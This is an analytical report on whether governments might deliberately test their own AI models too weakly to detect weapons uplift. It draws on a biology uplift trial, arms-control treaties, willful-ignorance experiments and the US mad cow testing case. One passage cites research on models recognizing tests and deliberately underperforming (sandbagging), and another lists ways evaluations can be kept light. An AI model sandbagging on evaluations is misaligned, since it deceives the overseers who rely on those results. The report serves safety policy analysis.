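# Strategic ignorance by states testing their own AI models for weapons uplift

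## Weapons uplift, how it is tested, and what a ban would require

Weapons uplift is the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI model. Governments and AI companies worry about it mainly for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and for major cyberattacks, where lack of skill has kept many would-be attackers from getting far. A government that promised other countries to keep its companies' models from giving such help would first have to find out what those models can do, and it might prefer not to know. If a test revealed uplift, the government might have to restrict a product, inform its rivals and hurt a company whose success it treats as a national interest, so it would have a reason to run tests too weak to find anything. This would be a case of strategic ignorance, in which a person or institution chooses not to learn a fact because knowing it would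 have unwelcome consequences.

Whether a weak test can pass for a serious one depends on how people measure uplift in the first place.

### Uplift and the tests for it

Uplift is how much access to a model raises a person's chance of completing a task involved in making a weapon, compared with the same person using everything else available, such as textbooks, search engines and videos. If p₀ is the chance without the model and p₁ is the chance with it, researchers express uplift as either the difference (p₁ − p₀) or the ratio (p₁ / p₀). Uplift therefore depends on the person. A model might help a beginner more, by solving problems that an expert would find trivial, or it might help an expert more, because the expert can tell a good answer from a wrong one.

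The cheapest kind of test is a question set. The tester gives the model written problems, marks the answers, and usually compares the score with that of human specialists. Two well-known sets in biology are the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat on the next model, but they involve no user or laboratory, so they measure neither p₀ nor p₁, and the tester has to infer uplift from the score.

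In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or weapons chemist takes the attacker's role, questions the model at length, and judges whether its replies would advance a real project. The result depends on a few people's judgment, and it varies with how much time they have, how well they prompt, and whether the developer gives them a version of the model without refusals. Drawing out the most a model can do, by these means or by connecting it to software tools, is called elicitation. A red team that gets only refusals during a two-day test learns something about the refusals but very little about the model's capabilities.

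The third kind of test is a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. It is the only one of the three that estimates p₀ and p₁ directly, but it is slow and expensive. Testers cannot ask participants to make an actual weapon, so they use stand-in tasks.

### A trial that found no significant uplift

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of this sort. Between June and August 2025 they brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without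 safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Nobody taught the participants the methods. For each task, they received a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant reagents, and they could make as many attempts as they liked. The trial centered on a series of three tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling DNA from fragments, and producing a harmless type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

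Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). On its face this is a negative finding, meaning that the test found no prohibited uplift. But the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

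Other measurements in the same trial are weak evidence of some uplift. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The most suggestive case was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models against 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the fact, they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above one. The best guess is therefore modest uplift, though no uplift is still possible and very large uplift is unlikely.

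So few people in either group finished that the trial had a limited ability to detect an effect. The researchers had assumed before the trial that completion rates would be 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At roughly those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). With the rates they actually saw, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds from a base rate of 6.6% raises the completion rate to roughly 12%. Almost two out of three such trials would therefore fail to detect a model that nearly doubled the number of novices who complete the sequence.

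A negative finding from a test with 36% power provides only weak reassurance. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to double the odds or have no effect, and the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After a negative finding, the official should still put the probability of uplift at about 40%. If the test had 90% power, the same finding would lower that probability to about 10%.

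Low statistical power is only one reason the trial could have missed real uplift. It tested beginners who had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to look at. Participants struggled most with DNA assembly, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Better-trained users, or models connected to specialized biology software, might have done better, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models date from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced them several times. Tests can also overstate uplift. The paper's main lesson for question sets is that high scores on them may exaggerate how much a beginner gains in the lab.

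The trial's designers wanted an answer, registered their plan in advance and published the shortfall in power themselves. The trial therefore doesn't count as light testing, meaning testing with so little effort, access or statistical power that it would probably miss uplift that exists. But if people who were trying to find an effect ended up with 36% power, a government that would rather not find one could reach a similar figure without doing anything that looked improper.

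### What existing treaties require

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes Article III as an undertaking not to transfer such weapons or to assist "anyone" in acquiring them. The treaty's own wording is narrower. It bans transfers to any recipient whatsoever, but its ban on assistance covers only help to states, groups of states and international organizations, and so does not cover help to an individual using a chatbot.

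Article IV is the more useful clause for dealing with private persons. It requires each party to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. That plainly covers a weapon-maker at home, but it is much less clear that it covers a domestic company whose model helps a weapon-maker abroad, since the weapon is then developed on another state's territory.

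Under Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced online by the Federation of American Scientists, each party undertakes never to assist, encourage or induce, "in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids to states. Article VII requires parties to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing the same things, including through criminal law. On a broad reading, a chatbot's step-by-step guidance on a nerve agent counts as assistance. It is less clear whether a government that merely allows a company to sell a general-purpose model has itself assisted a buyer who misuses it. That depends partly on what the government knew.

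UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including those that have not joined these treaties. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must outlaw the acquisition of such weapons by those actors, and assistance to them, and keep effective domestic controls over related materials. Those materials include technology covered by the relevant treaties and arrangements or by national control lists. A state could therefore bring a dangerous model under the resolution by adding it to its control list, but each state decides whether to do so.

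Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed parties from helping other states build nuclear weapons. No comparable disarmament treaty covers major cyberattacks.

None of these texts mentions AI models or requires a state to test one. One can argue, with some force, that a duty to prevent implies a duty to check, but that argument has to rest on general principles because no treaty article states such a duty. As the texts stand, a government can enact every law they call for without measuring what its companies' models can do.

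### The diplomatic position in late 2026

A weapons-assistance ban would fill that gap. In this report, the term means an international rule requiring states to prevent AI models in their jurisdiction from giving serious help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or major cyberattacks. No such binding rule appears to exist as of December 2026.

Two proposals call for limits on AI, but neither binds governments. In March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western AI scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026.

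The talks between the United States and China matter more, since both are home to leading developers. They began with a topic close to weapons. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during a May 2026 summit in Beijing that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, which would meet by November. The two presidents also agreed then on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

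Testing was first mentioned publicly on November 10, when the Treasury released a speech by Bessent, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The speech, given in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, previewed the coming summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides, among other things, to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the two governments have publicly come to discussing uplift testing, but an exchange of practices would leave each side free to test as much or as little as it likes and to keep the results to itself. The alert channel covers incidents, so it applies only after something has gone wrong.

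The Shenzhen meeting produced little in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and in any case it concerns how armies use AI. VOA also quotes Trump as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details in the Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. In the same report, Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that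 neither country has much incentive to restrict its own capabilities if it doubts that the other will. The leaders' next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

### A simple hypothetical treaty

Most older arms treaties cover things an inspector can count or weigh, such as artillery shells or plutonium. A ban on uplift would instead depend on a statistical estimate of what people can do with a piece of software. Its drafters would have to specify how much uplift counts as serious help, for what kind of user, and compared with what. Suppose they banned any model that doubles a novice's success rate on laboratory tasks like those in the Hong trial. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is below that limit, but the interval around it extends well above the limit. A state could therefore honestly report that it had found no breach when its model had in fact exceeded the limit.

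A simple treaty is enough to show the incentive problem. Each party tests the AI models that companies develop on its territory. If a test shows that a model provides prohibited uplift (a positive finding), the state must restrict the model, notify the other parties and admit their inspectors. These are finding-triggered duties because they begin only after a positive finding. After a negative finding, the state has no further duties and the company may sell its model as before.

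The treaty sets no minimum for the effort, access or statistical power of the tests. Real drafters would probably try to add one, but leaving it out shows what the state's own incentives would produce. All three duties burden the state: restriction loses the company customers, notification reveals to rivals where the country's most capable models stand, and inspection lets foreigners into the company's premises. All three also depend on the result of the state's own tests. If the state ran a trial with the same statistical power as Hong and colleagues' on a model that really did double a novice's odds, it would incur the duties a little more than one time in three.

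## What strategic ignorance is and how it differs from concealment

If a government's trial would catch a dangerous model only one time in three, the government may have run the best trial it could, or it may have chosen the trial's size because it would probably miss the danger. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the government suspected, what else it could have done, and why it didn't do it.

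### Three conditions

A state is strategically ignorant of a fact if it suspects the fact, could find out with reasonable effort, and chooses not to because of the consequences of knowing.

The government in this hypothetical case meets all three conditions. Its scientists report that a new model has outscored specialist virologists on a question set. The model comes from the country's national champion, a company whose success the government treats as a national interest. The health ministry offers to run a large laboratory trial, but an official reminds the cabinet that a positive finding would bring in foreign inspectors, and the cabinet pays for two days of red-teaming instead.

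A state suspects uplift only when it has a specific reason to think uplift may well exist, and is merely uninformed without one. Such a reason could be a high test score, a warning from the developer's own staff, or a positive finding about a similar foreign model.

The cost of finding out must be reasonable relative to the harm at issue, but it need not be low. Kornhauser, in a chapter of *Deliberate Ignorance*, notes that requiring the cost to be low fits poorly with cases of collective ignorance. A trial with several hundred participants is a large expense for a university but a minor one for a government worried about an engineered virus. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people have a duty to inquire when evidence is easy to get and would help a well-meaning person act better. The second condition applies a similar idea to states.

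Motive is the hardest of the three to prove. An investigator can ask whether the same government, with the same budget, would have run a stronger test if a positive finding carried no duties, or if the model had belonged to a foreign company. Governments usually act for several reasons, so it is enough that the consequences of knowing tipped the decision.

Strategic ignorance differs from light testing, which describes only how weak a test is. A poor country may test lightly in good faith, and strategic ignorance can involve not testing at all.

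### Concealment and other neighbors

Suppose a government runs the large trial, gets a positive finding, classifies the report and tells its treaty partners that it has found no breach. This is concealment, because the government hides what it knows. Somebody has to lie, and the lie could later come out through the report or the people who ran the trial. A strategically ignorant government, by contrast, can truthfully say it has no finding of prohibited uplift.

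Ockenfels and Werner studied concealment in an experiment that Spiekermann describes, in which 701 members of the German public said how they would split either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. When the stranger would learn which sum was available, 2.6% chose to give exactly €500 out of the €3,000, compared with 7.6% when the stranger would not, presumably so that the gift would look like an even split of €1,000.

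A state that lacks the capacity to test does not meet the second condition. A small country might host the subsidiary that trains a powerful model, suspect uplift and sincerely want to know, yet have no suitable laboratory and no way to make the foreign parent company hand over a version that doesn't refuse requests. But a lack of capacity can itself be a choice. If a rich state leaves its testing institute without biologists for five budgets in a row while its scientists ask for them, it has still decided not to look, only earlier.

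A careless state has no motive for leaving a model untested. For example, a ministry might test a model thoroughly in March and not think to test it again after the company connects it to DNA-design software in June. Pointing out the gap is a reasonable way to tell carelessness from strategic ignorance, because a careless ministry will run the test, while a strategically ignorant one will look for a reason to wait.

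Some tests are not worth paying for. A government might decline to pay for a trial of a small model that scores worse on every relevant question set than models anyone can download and careful trials have already cleared. It would decline even if a positive finding had no consequences. Officials can blur the difference between this and strategic ignorance by counting treaty duties as part of the test's price. If the trial looks worthwhile until someone adds the inspections and lost sales that would follow a positive finding, declining it is strategic ignorance.

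A test can also mislead a government that wants the truth. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A government that commissioned a thorough test and got a negative result for this reason would be mistaken, but not strategically ignorant, because it had not refrained from trying to find out. Some researchers propose extra training to bring out the hidden ability, and Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of the skill. If a government saw signs of sandbagging but rejected this training for fear of what it would reveal, that would be strategic ignorance.

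### When ministers don't know and an agency does

A harder case arises when one part of a state has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. Suppose an intelligence agency tests the national champion's model for its own hacking operations and finds that the model greatly helps unskilled people break into networks. The agency tells nobody. Ministers, who have never asked what the agency knows, sign a declaration that the state has found no prohibited uplift.

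The finding is in government files, and government employees may be acting on it every day, so the ignorance of the people who speak for the state may not make the state ignorant. Kornhauser draws on philosophical work which holds that even one person's knowledge is not entirely inside that person's mind. If a notebook can hold part of what a person knows, an agency's database can plausibly hold part of what a state knows. On this view, the state is concealing uplift although no minister has lied.

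The ministers are also strategically ignorant if they suspected something and arranged for the agency not to brief them. If ordinary secrecy rules kept the finding from them and they had no reason to suspect it, they are only uninformed. A single declaration can therefore involve both concealment by the state and strategic ignorance by its ministers. The law has its own rules about whose knowledge counts, including willful blindness, which treats some people who avoid confirming a fact as if they knew it.

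### Experiments on people who decline to look

Most of the experimental evidence builds on a game from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), designed to test whether generous people really care about the results of their generosity. One player, the dictator, chooses between two options that determine what both players get, and the other, the receiver, has no say. In the basic version, option A pays the dictator $6 and the receiver $1, while option B pays each of them $5. Spiekermann reports that 74% of dictators gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

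The second version hid the receiver's payoffs. Dictators still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but there was an even chance that the receiver's payoffs were the other way round, so that A was better for both players. A dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Yet 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among dictators who did click and found that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, only 25% took it. A dictator who cared only about how the money was divided would always have clicked, since the free information could change the right choice.

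One objection is that clicking takes effort and delays the payout, and that people may feel less guilty about a harmful omission than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, addressed this by giving dictators two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payoffs and one that did not. Each dictator had to open one, and the experimenters could not tell who chose which. Still, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The experiment had only 54 participants, including receivers, so it supports the original result but does not measure it precisely.

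*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compiled 14 later studies of the game and found that 45% of participants (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%. Fewer people avoid information when it is easier to get. In one experiment the paper reviews, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when participants had to make an active choice, and rarest when the default was to reveal. The paper also notes that inattention may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. Inattentive participants are comparable to the careless ministry.

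In *Ignorance by choice*, the first meta-analysis, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) examined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40% avoided easily available information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two members of the team put the rate of altruistic choices at 55% when the facts were in plain view and 39% when people could avoid them.

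The same article found that people who chose to look were seven points more likely to be altruistic than people who were given the facts without asking. This is some evidence that those who stayed ignorant were disproportionately people who wanted an excuse, but the gap could also arise if people who would take the $6 regardless saw no reason to look, leaving a more generous group among those who did. Such people would be just as selfish when told the facts, so they cannot explain the fall from 55% to 39%. The fall is therefore better evidence that some people use ignorance as an excuse, though inattention could account for part of it.

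Researchers disagree about what the excuse consists of. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann suggests that some participants may instead believe that fairness binds them only when they are certain of the consequences. Fahrenwaldt and tho Pesch complain that nobody has specified the "moral wiggle room" idea as a theory, and that studies therefore define and test it differently. Spiekermann's suggestion is the most interesting for treaties, because when a duty is triggered by a finding, that belief becomes part of the rules and the state really does owe less until it knows more.

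### From individuals to governments

These results apply only partly to governments. In the game, a dictator who looks can still take the $6, so knowing brings nothing worse than discomfort. A government that must act on what it finds has more to lose, and it might avoid a strong test out of calculation, without deceiving itself. In this respect the experiments may understate the temptation not to look. But a government also has a reason to look that the dictators lack, because its own citizens could die in an attack that its company's model made easier, whereas the information dictators avoid never affects their own pay.

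A government doesn't decide as one person whether to learn what its AI model can do. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) avoids treating an organization as having one strategic intent imposed by its leaders. A budget officer who trims a trial, a laboratory director who avoids a fight with the company and a minister who doesn't ask for details may each have an ordinary reason, and together they produce a test that finds nothing. Spiekermann argues that groups make this kind of ignorance easier, because people can more easily keep a biased belief when their peers share it. But groups also contain dissenters, and one scientist can order a test that everyone else preferred to skip.

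Sociologists have studied institutions more directly. The sociologist Linsey McGoey told the magazine New Humanist that psychologists and behavioral economists usually define strategic ignorance as the personal avoidance of uncomfortable facts, while sociologists and historians tend to treat it as the use of what is unknown to gain or keep power. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012), she examined how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She found that physicians, regulators and manufacturers often competed to show that they had known the least about a drug's safety and efficacy. This is a single case, but it involves a state agency judging a company's product, so it is closer to AI testing than any dictator game is.

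### How to keep a test light

A government that wants a weak test can usually get one through choices that have respectable explanations. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what must be true before a clean result means that a model is safe: the testers have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, their stand-in tasks measure the dangerous ones well, and they have drawn out what the model can do. A tester can fall short on any of these and still produce a report that looks sound.

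The simplest way to stay ignorant is to test only the version that refuses dangerous requests. The justification is that the public uses this version. But attackers may get around the refusals with clever prompts, remove them by further training, or steal the underlying model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for tests both with and without safeguards. Its review of practice in early 2025 found that companies rarely tested both versions and that outside evaluators mostly tested the one with safeguards.

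Weak elicitation can hide even more. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When other researchers put the same model into a better software framework, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A government that stopped after the first test would have reported that the model was weak. No method can show that elicitation has reached a model's limit, so a test can only establish the minimum a model can do. Calling every incomplete test light for that reason would be unfair. A fairer standard, which Barnett and Thiergart also use, is whether the testers are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than the attackers they are worried about.

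A government can also limit staff and time by hiring two virologists for a week when the work needs ten for three months. It can easily explain the shortfall by pointing out that few specialists have security clearances.

A government can make a positive finding unlikely by setting the threshold too high, even if the test itself is excellent. For example, if a ban covers models that double a novice's success rate, the government might declare a positive finding only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above a doubling. This rule sounds like scientific caution, even though a model that exactly doubles the success rate would produce a positive finding only about 2.5% of the time, however many people took part.

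Testers can also stop a trial before it produces a result. If the early data look bad, a ministry might end the trial and cite the budget, or cite the release of a newer model, an excuse that is nearly always available because companies release models so often.

If a government leaves the test to the developer, the party with the most to lose makes all these choices. The government can say that the developer knows its model best, but it may learn very little from the test. Bowen and colleagues criticize Meta for a single sentence in which the company said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from its Llama 3.1 model. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards.

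Finally, a government can let several bodies run tests and never combine the results. The health ministry might have question-set scores, the army a red-team report, and a university a small trial. Each result is ambiguous, and nobody is responsible for deciding what they mean together.

### A worked example of statistical power

The effect of choosing too few participants is easy to calculate but hard to see in a finished report. Suppose a model doubles the share of novices who complete a task, from 10% to 20%. A trial with n people in each group (or arm) counts as positive if the measured difference is statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

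The true difference is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Chance makes the measured difference vary around this value, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90/n + 0.20 × 0.80/n) = √(0.25/n).

With 20 people in each arm, the standard error is √0.0125, or about 0.112. To be significant, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.22, which is more than twice the true difference of 0.10. The true difference is 0.10/0.112 = 0.89 standard errors, so the measured difference must exceed it by more than 1.07 standard errors by chance. If the measured difference is normally distributed, the probability of this is about 14%.

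With 200 people in each arm, the standard error falls to √0.00125, or about 0.035, so a measured difference of 0.07 is enough for statistical significance. The true difference is now 2.83 standard errors, which is 0.87 above the 1.96 that the test requires. The trial therefore misses the effect only if chance lowers the measured difference by more than 0.87 standard errors, which gives it a power of about 81%.

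| People in each arm | Standard error | Difference needed for significance | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | 22 points | 14% |
| 77 | 0.057 | 11 points | 42% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 7 points | 81% |

The trial in the middle row is roughly the size of the Hong trial. The figure for the smallest trial is too high, because the normal approximation is rough when so few people succeed. Fisher's exact test, which does not use the approximation, would detect the doubling only about 7% of the time.

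On the approximate figures, the small trial would give a negative finding 86% of the time if the model doubled the success rate, and at least 95% of the time if the model had no effect. Its result is therefore even less reassuring than the Hong trial's.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody compiles the results. If ten agencies each ran the small trial on this model, one or two would probably get a positive finding. The government could dismiss it as a false alarm, since ten such trials of a harmless model would also produce at least one significant difference, in either direction, about 40% of the time. Pooling the data would give the equivalent of one trial with 200 people in each arm, which would have an 81% chance of detecting the doubling.

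## Why a state may gain by testing lightly

A government can weaken a test without looking dishonest, but it still needs a reason to want a weak one. The argument that it often has such a reason rests on four premises:

1. Heavy duties follow only from a positive finding.
2. Their cost falls on a national champion, while much of the benefit goes abroad.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a clean report based on a thin test from one based on a thorough test.
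4. Knowing about uplift brings the state little that it can use.

If all four are true, a state that tests thoroughly spends heavily on other people's safety when it could get an equally good clean report for less by testing lightly.

### Duties that begin with a finding

The simple hypothetical treaty makes the first premise true by design, because a finding triggers every one of its heavy duties. It is less obvious that governments respond to such rules by testing less. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulated companies and institutions do something similar, because obligations that rise with assessed risk give them an incentive to minimize their formal exposure instead of the harm itself. The white paper is theoretical and presents no data.

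Disease reporting provides some evidence of how governments handle damaging information. The International Health Regulations of 1969 required states to report certain diseases to the World Health Organization. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* says that states often failed to do so and routinely imposed excessive trade and travel restrictions. It also mentions that China feared early in the SARS epidemic that disclosure would harm its economy and trade. That fear was reasonable, since hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, though some guests would have stayed away because of the disease whatever the government reported.

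Most of these governments probably knew about the outbreaks they failed to report, so the record is better evidence of concealment than of strategic ignorance. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) also points out that a country reporting an outbreak may face trade and travel restrictions but may receive medical help, including vaccines. The hypothetical treaty offers a state nothing comparable for finding uplift.

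### Who pays: mad cow disease in the United States

Cattle testing is a well-documented case of a government controlling tests on its own industry. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease, and scientists believe that people can catch a human form of it by eating infected beef. The United States found its first case in December 2003, in a cow in Washington State. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Global Beef Trade* (2008) reports that other countries banned American beef within days and that many restrictions remained, usually in modified form, more than four years later. It estimates that the restrictions cost the country $11.0 billion in export sales from 2004 to 2007, about 86% of it in Japan and South Korea. Extra sales at home offset part of this, but the industry still lost between $1.5 billion and $2.7 billion in revenue each year.

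Creekstone Farms, a Kansas beef company, wanted to win back its customers by testing every animal it slaughtered, about 300,000 a year. It said the closed markets were costing it $200,000 a day. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) refused to let it buy the test kits, which the department restricted to approved laboratories. The department wrote that private testing for marketing conflicted with its duty to ensure sound testing and to "maintain domestic and international confidence in U.S. cattle and beef products". When Creekstone tried to join the approved program at Kansas State University, the department replied that BSE testing was "an inherently governmental function".

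Creekstone sued. In *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held by two votes to one that a 1913 law on animal medicines gave the department this power. The court did not decide whether the department had used the power reasonably, a claim that was still before the lower court.

The department was in effect objecting to light testing by a company, and it had a respectable scientific argument. The rapid test can detect BSE only in the last two or three months before symptoms appear, and symptoms take about five years on average to develop. Most American cattle are slaughtered before they are two years old. A clean result on such a young animal is therefore almost no evidence that it is uninfected, and the department feared that it would mislead buyers.

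Creekstone was also unlikely to find any infected cattle. The department later estimated that between four and seven of the country's 42 million adult cattle had BSE. At that rate, testing 300,000 animals a year would include one infected animal every 20 years or so, and the test would usually miss it. The department didn't have this estimate when it refused in 2004, so it may have feared a positive result, but it also had a more ordinary commercial reason to refuse. *Court says U.S. can block mad cow testing* (Wray, 2008) reports that large meat processors opposed the testing. They would have faced pressure to pay for the same tests if Creekstone's customers had come to expect them. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *USDA Can Block “Mad Cow” Testing*, the major packers made the same false-assurance argument as the department. The dissenting judge thought Creekstone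 only wanted to show foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as beef from their own countries.

The case of one cow is stronger evidence of strategic ignorance. In November 2004, a contract laboratory got three strongly positive readings from a cow's brain sample, and the department's own laboratory then got three more. A different confirmatory test was negative twice. The laboratory's scientists recommended further tests and wanted to send the sample to a reference laboratory in Weybridge, England, but headquarters refused. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Surveillance Program* (2006) records that officials refused because they had followed the protocol, because the confirmatory test was an international "gold standard", and because they believed more testing would undermine confidence in the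 department's protocols.

In June 2005, the inspector general asked another USDA agency to run one of the missing tests, and the result was positive. Weybridge then confirmed that the cow had BSE. According to an Associated Press story summarized in CIDRAP News' *Second US BSE case prompts change in testing policy* (2005), the inspector general had acted without the knowledge or consent of the agriculture secretary, Mike Johanns, who was "irked".

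This episode clearly meets two of the three conditions for strategic ignorance. Six strong readings were a specific reason for suspicion, and a few more laboratory tests would have cost very little. The third condition, motive, is less certain. Officials who want to protect confidence in a protocol are worried about the consequences of a result, but they can also sincerely believe that a protocol is worthless if they abandon it whenever a result looks odd. The USDA Office of Inspector General blamed rigid protocols and poor quality control, and did not accuse anyone of wanting to miss the disease.

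The later cut in national testing is weaker evidence, although it was very large. According to USDA's *BSE Surveillance Information Center*, the department collected 787,711 samples between June 2004 and August 2006, or about 364,000 a year. It then reduced the number to about 40,000 a year, a fall of almost 90%, and in 2016 to 25,000. (The figure of about 759,000 in CIDRAP News' *USDA to cut back BSE testing program* (2006) dates from July 2006, before the larger program ended.)

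But the larger program had been temporary from the start, and it had achieved its main purpose of finding out how common BSE was. The department continued to test the animals most likely to be infected, such as those that could not walk, and it calculated that 40,000 samples would reveal any rise in the disease. It also announced the cut openly. Supermarket News quotes Johanns as saying that it would have been "enormously disingenuous" to wait until foreign markets reopened before announcing it. One critic in the same article called the cut premature because the country had not yet regained its lost exports. If the critic was right, more testing would have served the beef industry's interests.

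The beef case supports the claims that a finding can cost a national industry billions and that officials will sometimes discourage a test for reasons other than its price. It gives little support to the claim that the benefits of testing go abroad, because Americans eat most American beef. Other safeguards also kept the danger at home low. Cattle feed could not contain cattle remains, and slaughterhouses had to remove the riskiest tissue from every carcass, whatever the tests found.

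### Who benefits from a finding about AI

AI models fit the claim about benefits better. A company can sell its model worldwide, and a person who uses it to make a weapon may live in one country and attack another. If the victims were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4% would be American and 17% Chinese. The real shares could be very different, since attackers choose their targets and a large power has many enemies. Still, no state would keep the whole benefit of restricting its own company's model.

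It is less certain that a positive finding would hurt the company. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming test results can help developers, because a model that could assist with a cyberattack is evidently capable. Companies have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage. But Leicht observes that such results had not visibly affected whether companies released their models. Frightening results are good publicity only while they have no consequences, so they would lose most of that value under a treaty that restricted the model and sent in foreign inspectors.

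### What outsiders can learn from a clean report

The third premise matters because a report based on light testing would be useless to a state if other governments could tell that the testing was light. Suppose another government puts the chance of uplift at 30% before it sees a report, and that tests never raise a false alarm. A clean report from a test that catches uplift 90% of the time should lower that estimate to about 4%, while one from a test that catches uplift 10% of the time should lower it only to about 28%. If the government cannot tell which test produced the report and considers them equally likely, its estimate will be about 18% either way. It will then trust a state that tested lightly too much and a state that tested thoroughly too little.

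Foreign buyers of beef had an easier task because they could see how many animals the United States tested and by what methods. Japan's laboratories were already using two kinds of confirmatory test when American officials relied on one. Danny Matthews, an official from the Weybridge laboratory, told reporters that retesting the disputed cow had probably made the American program more credible. Without the retest, he said, foreign experts who knew the rapid test might have accused the department of suppressing information. Thorough testing benefited the United States because these outsiders could judge its quality.

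Outsiders know much less about tests of AI models. A report can give the number of participants in a trial, but readers cannot easily judge how skillfully the testers drew out the model's abilities. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) goes further and assumes that great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities. Tran argues that states may then deliberately keep their positions ambiguous, and that technically capable middle powers such as South Korea and Singapore can gain influence by certifying systems for both sides. If both sides trusted such a certifier, the third premise would no longer hold.

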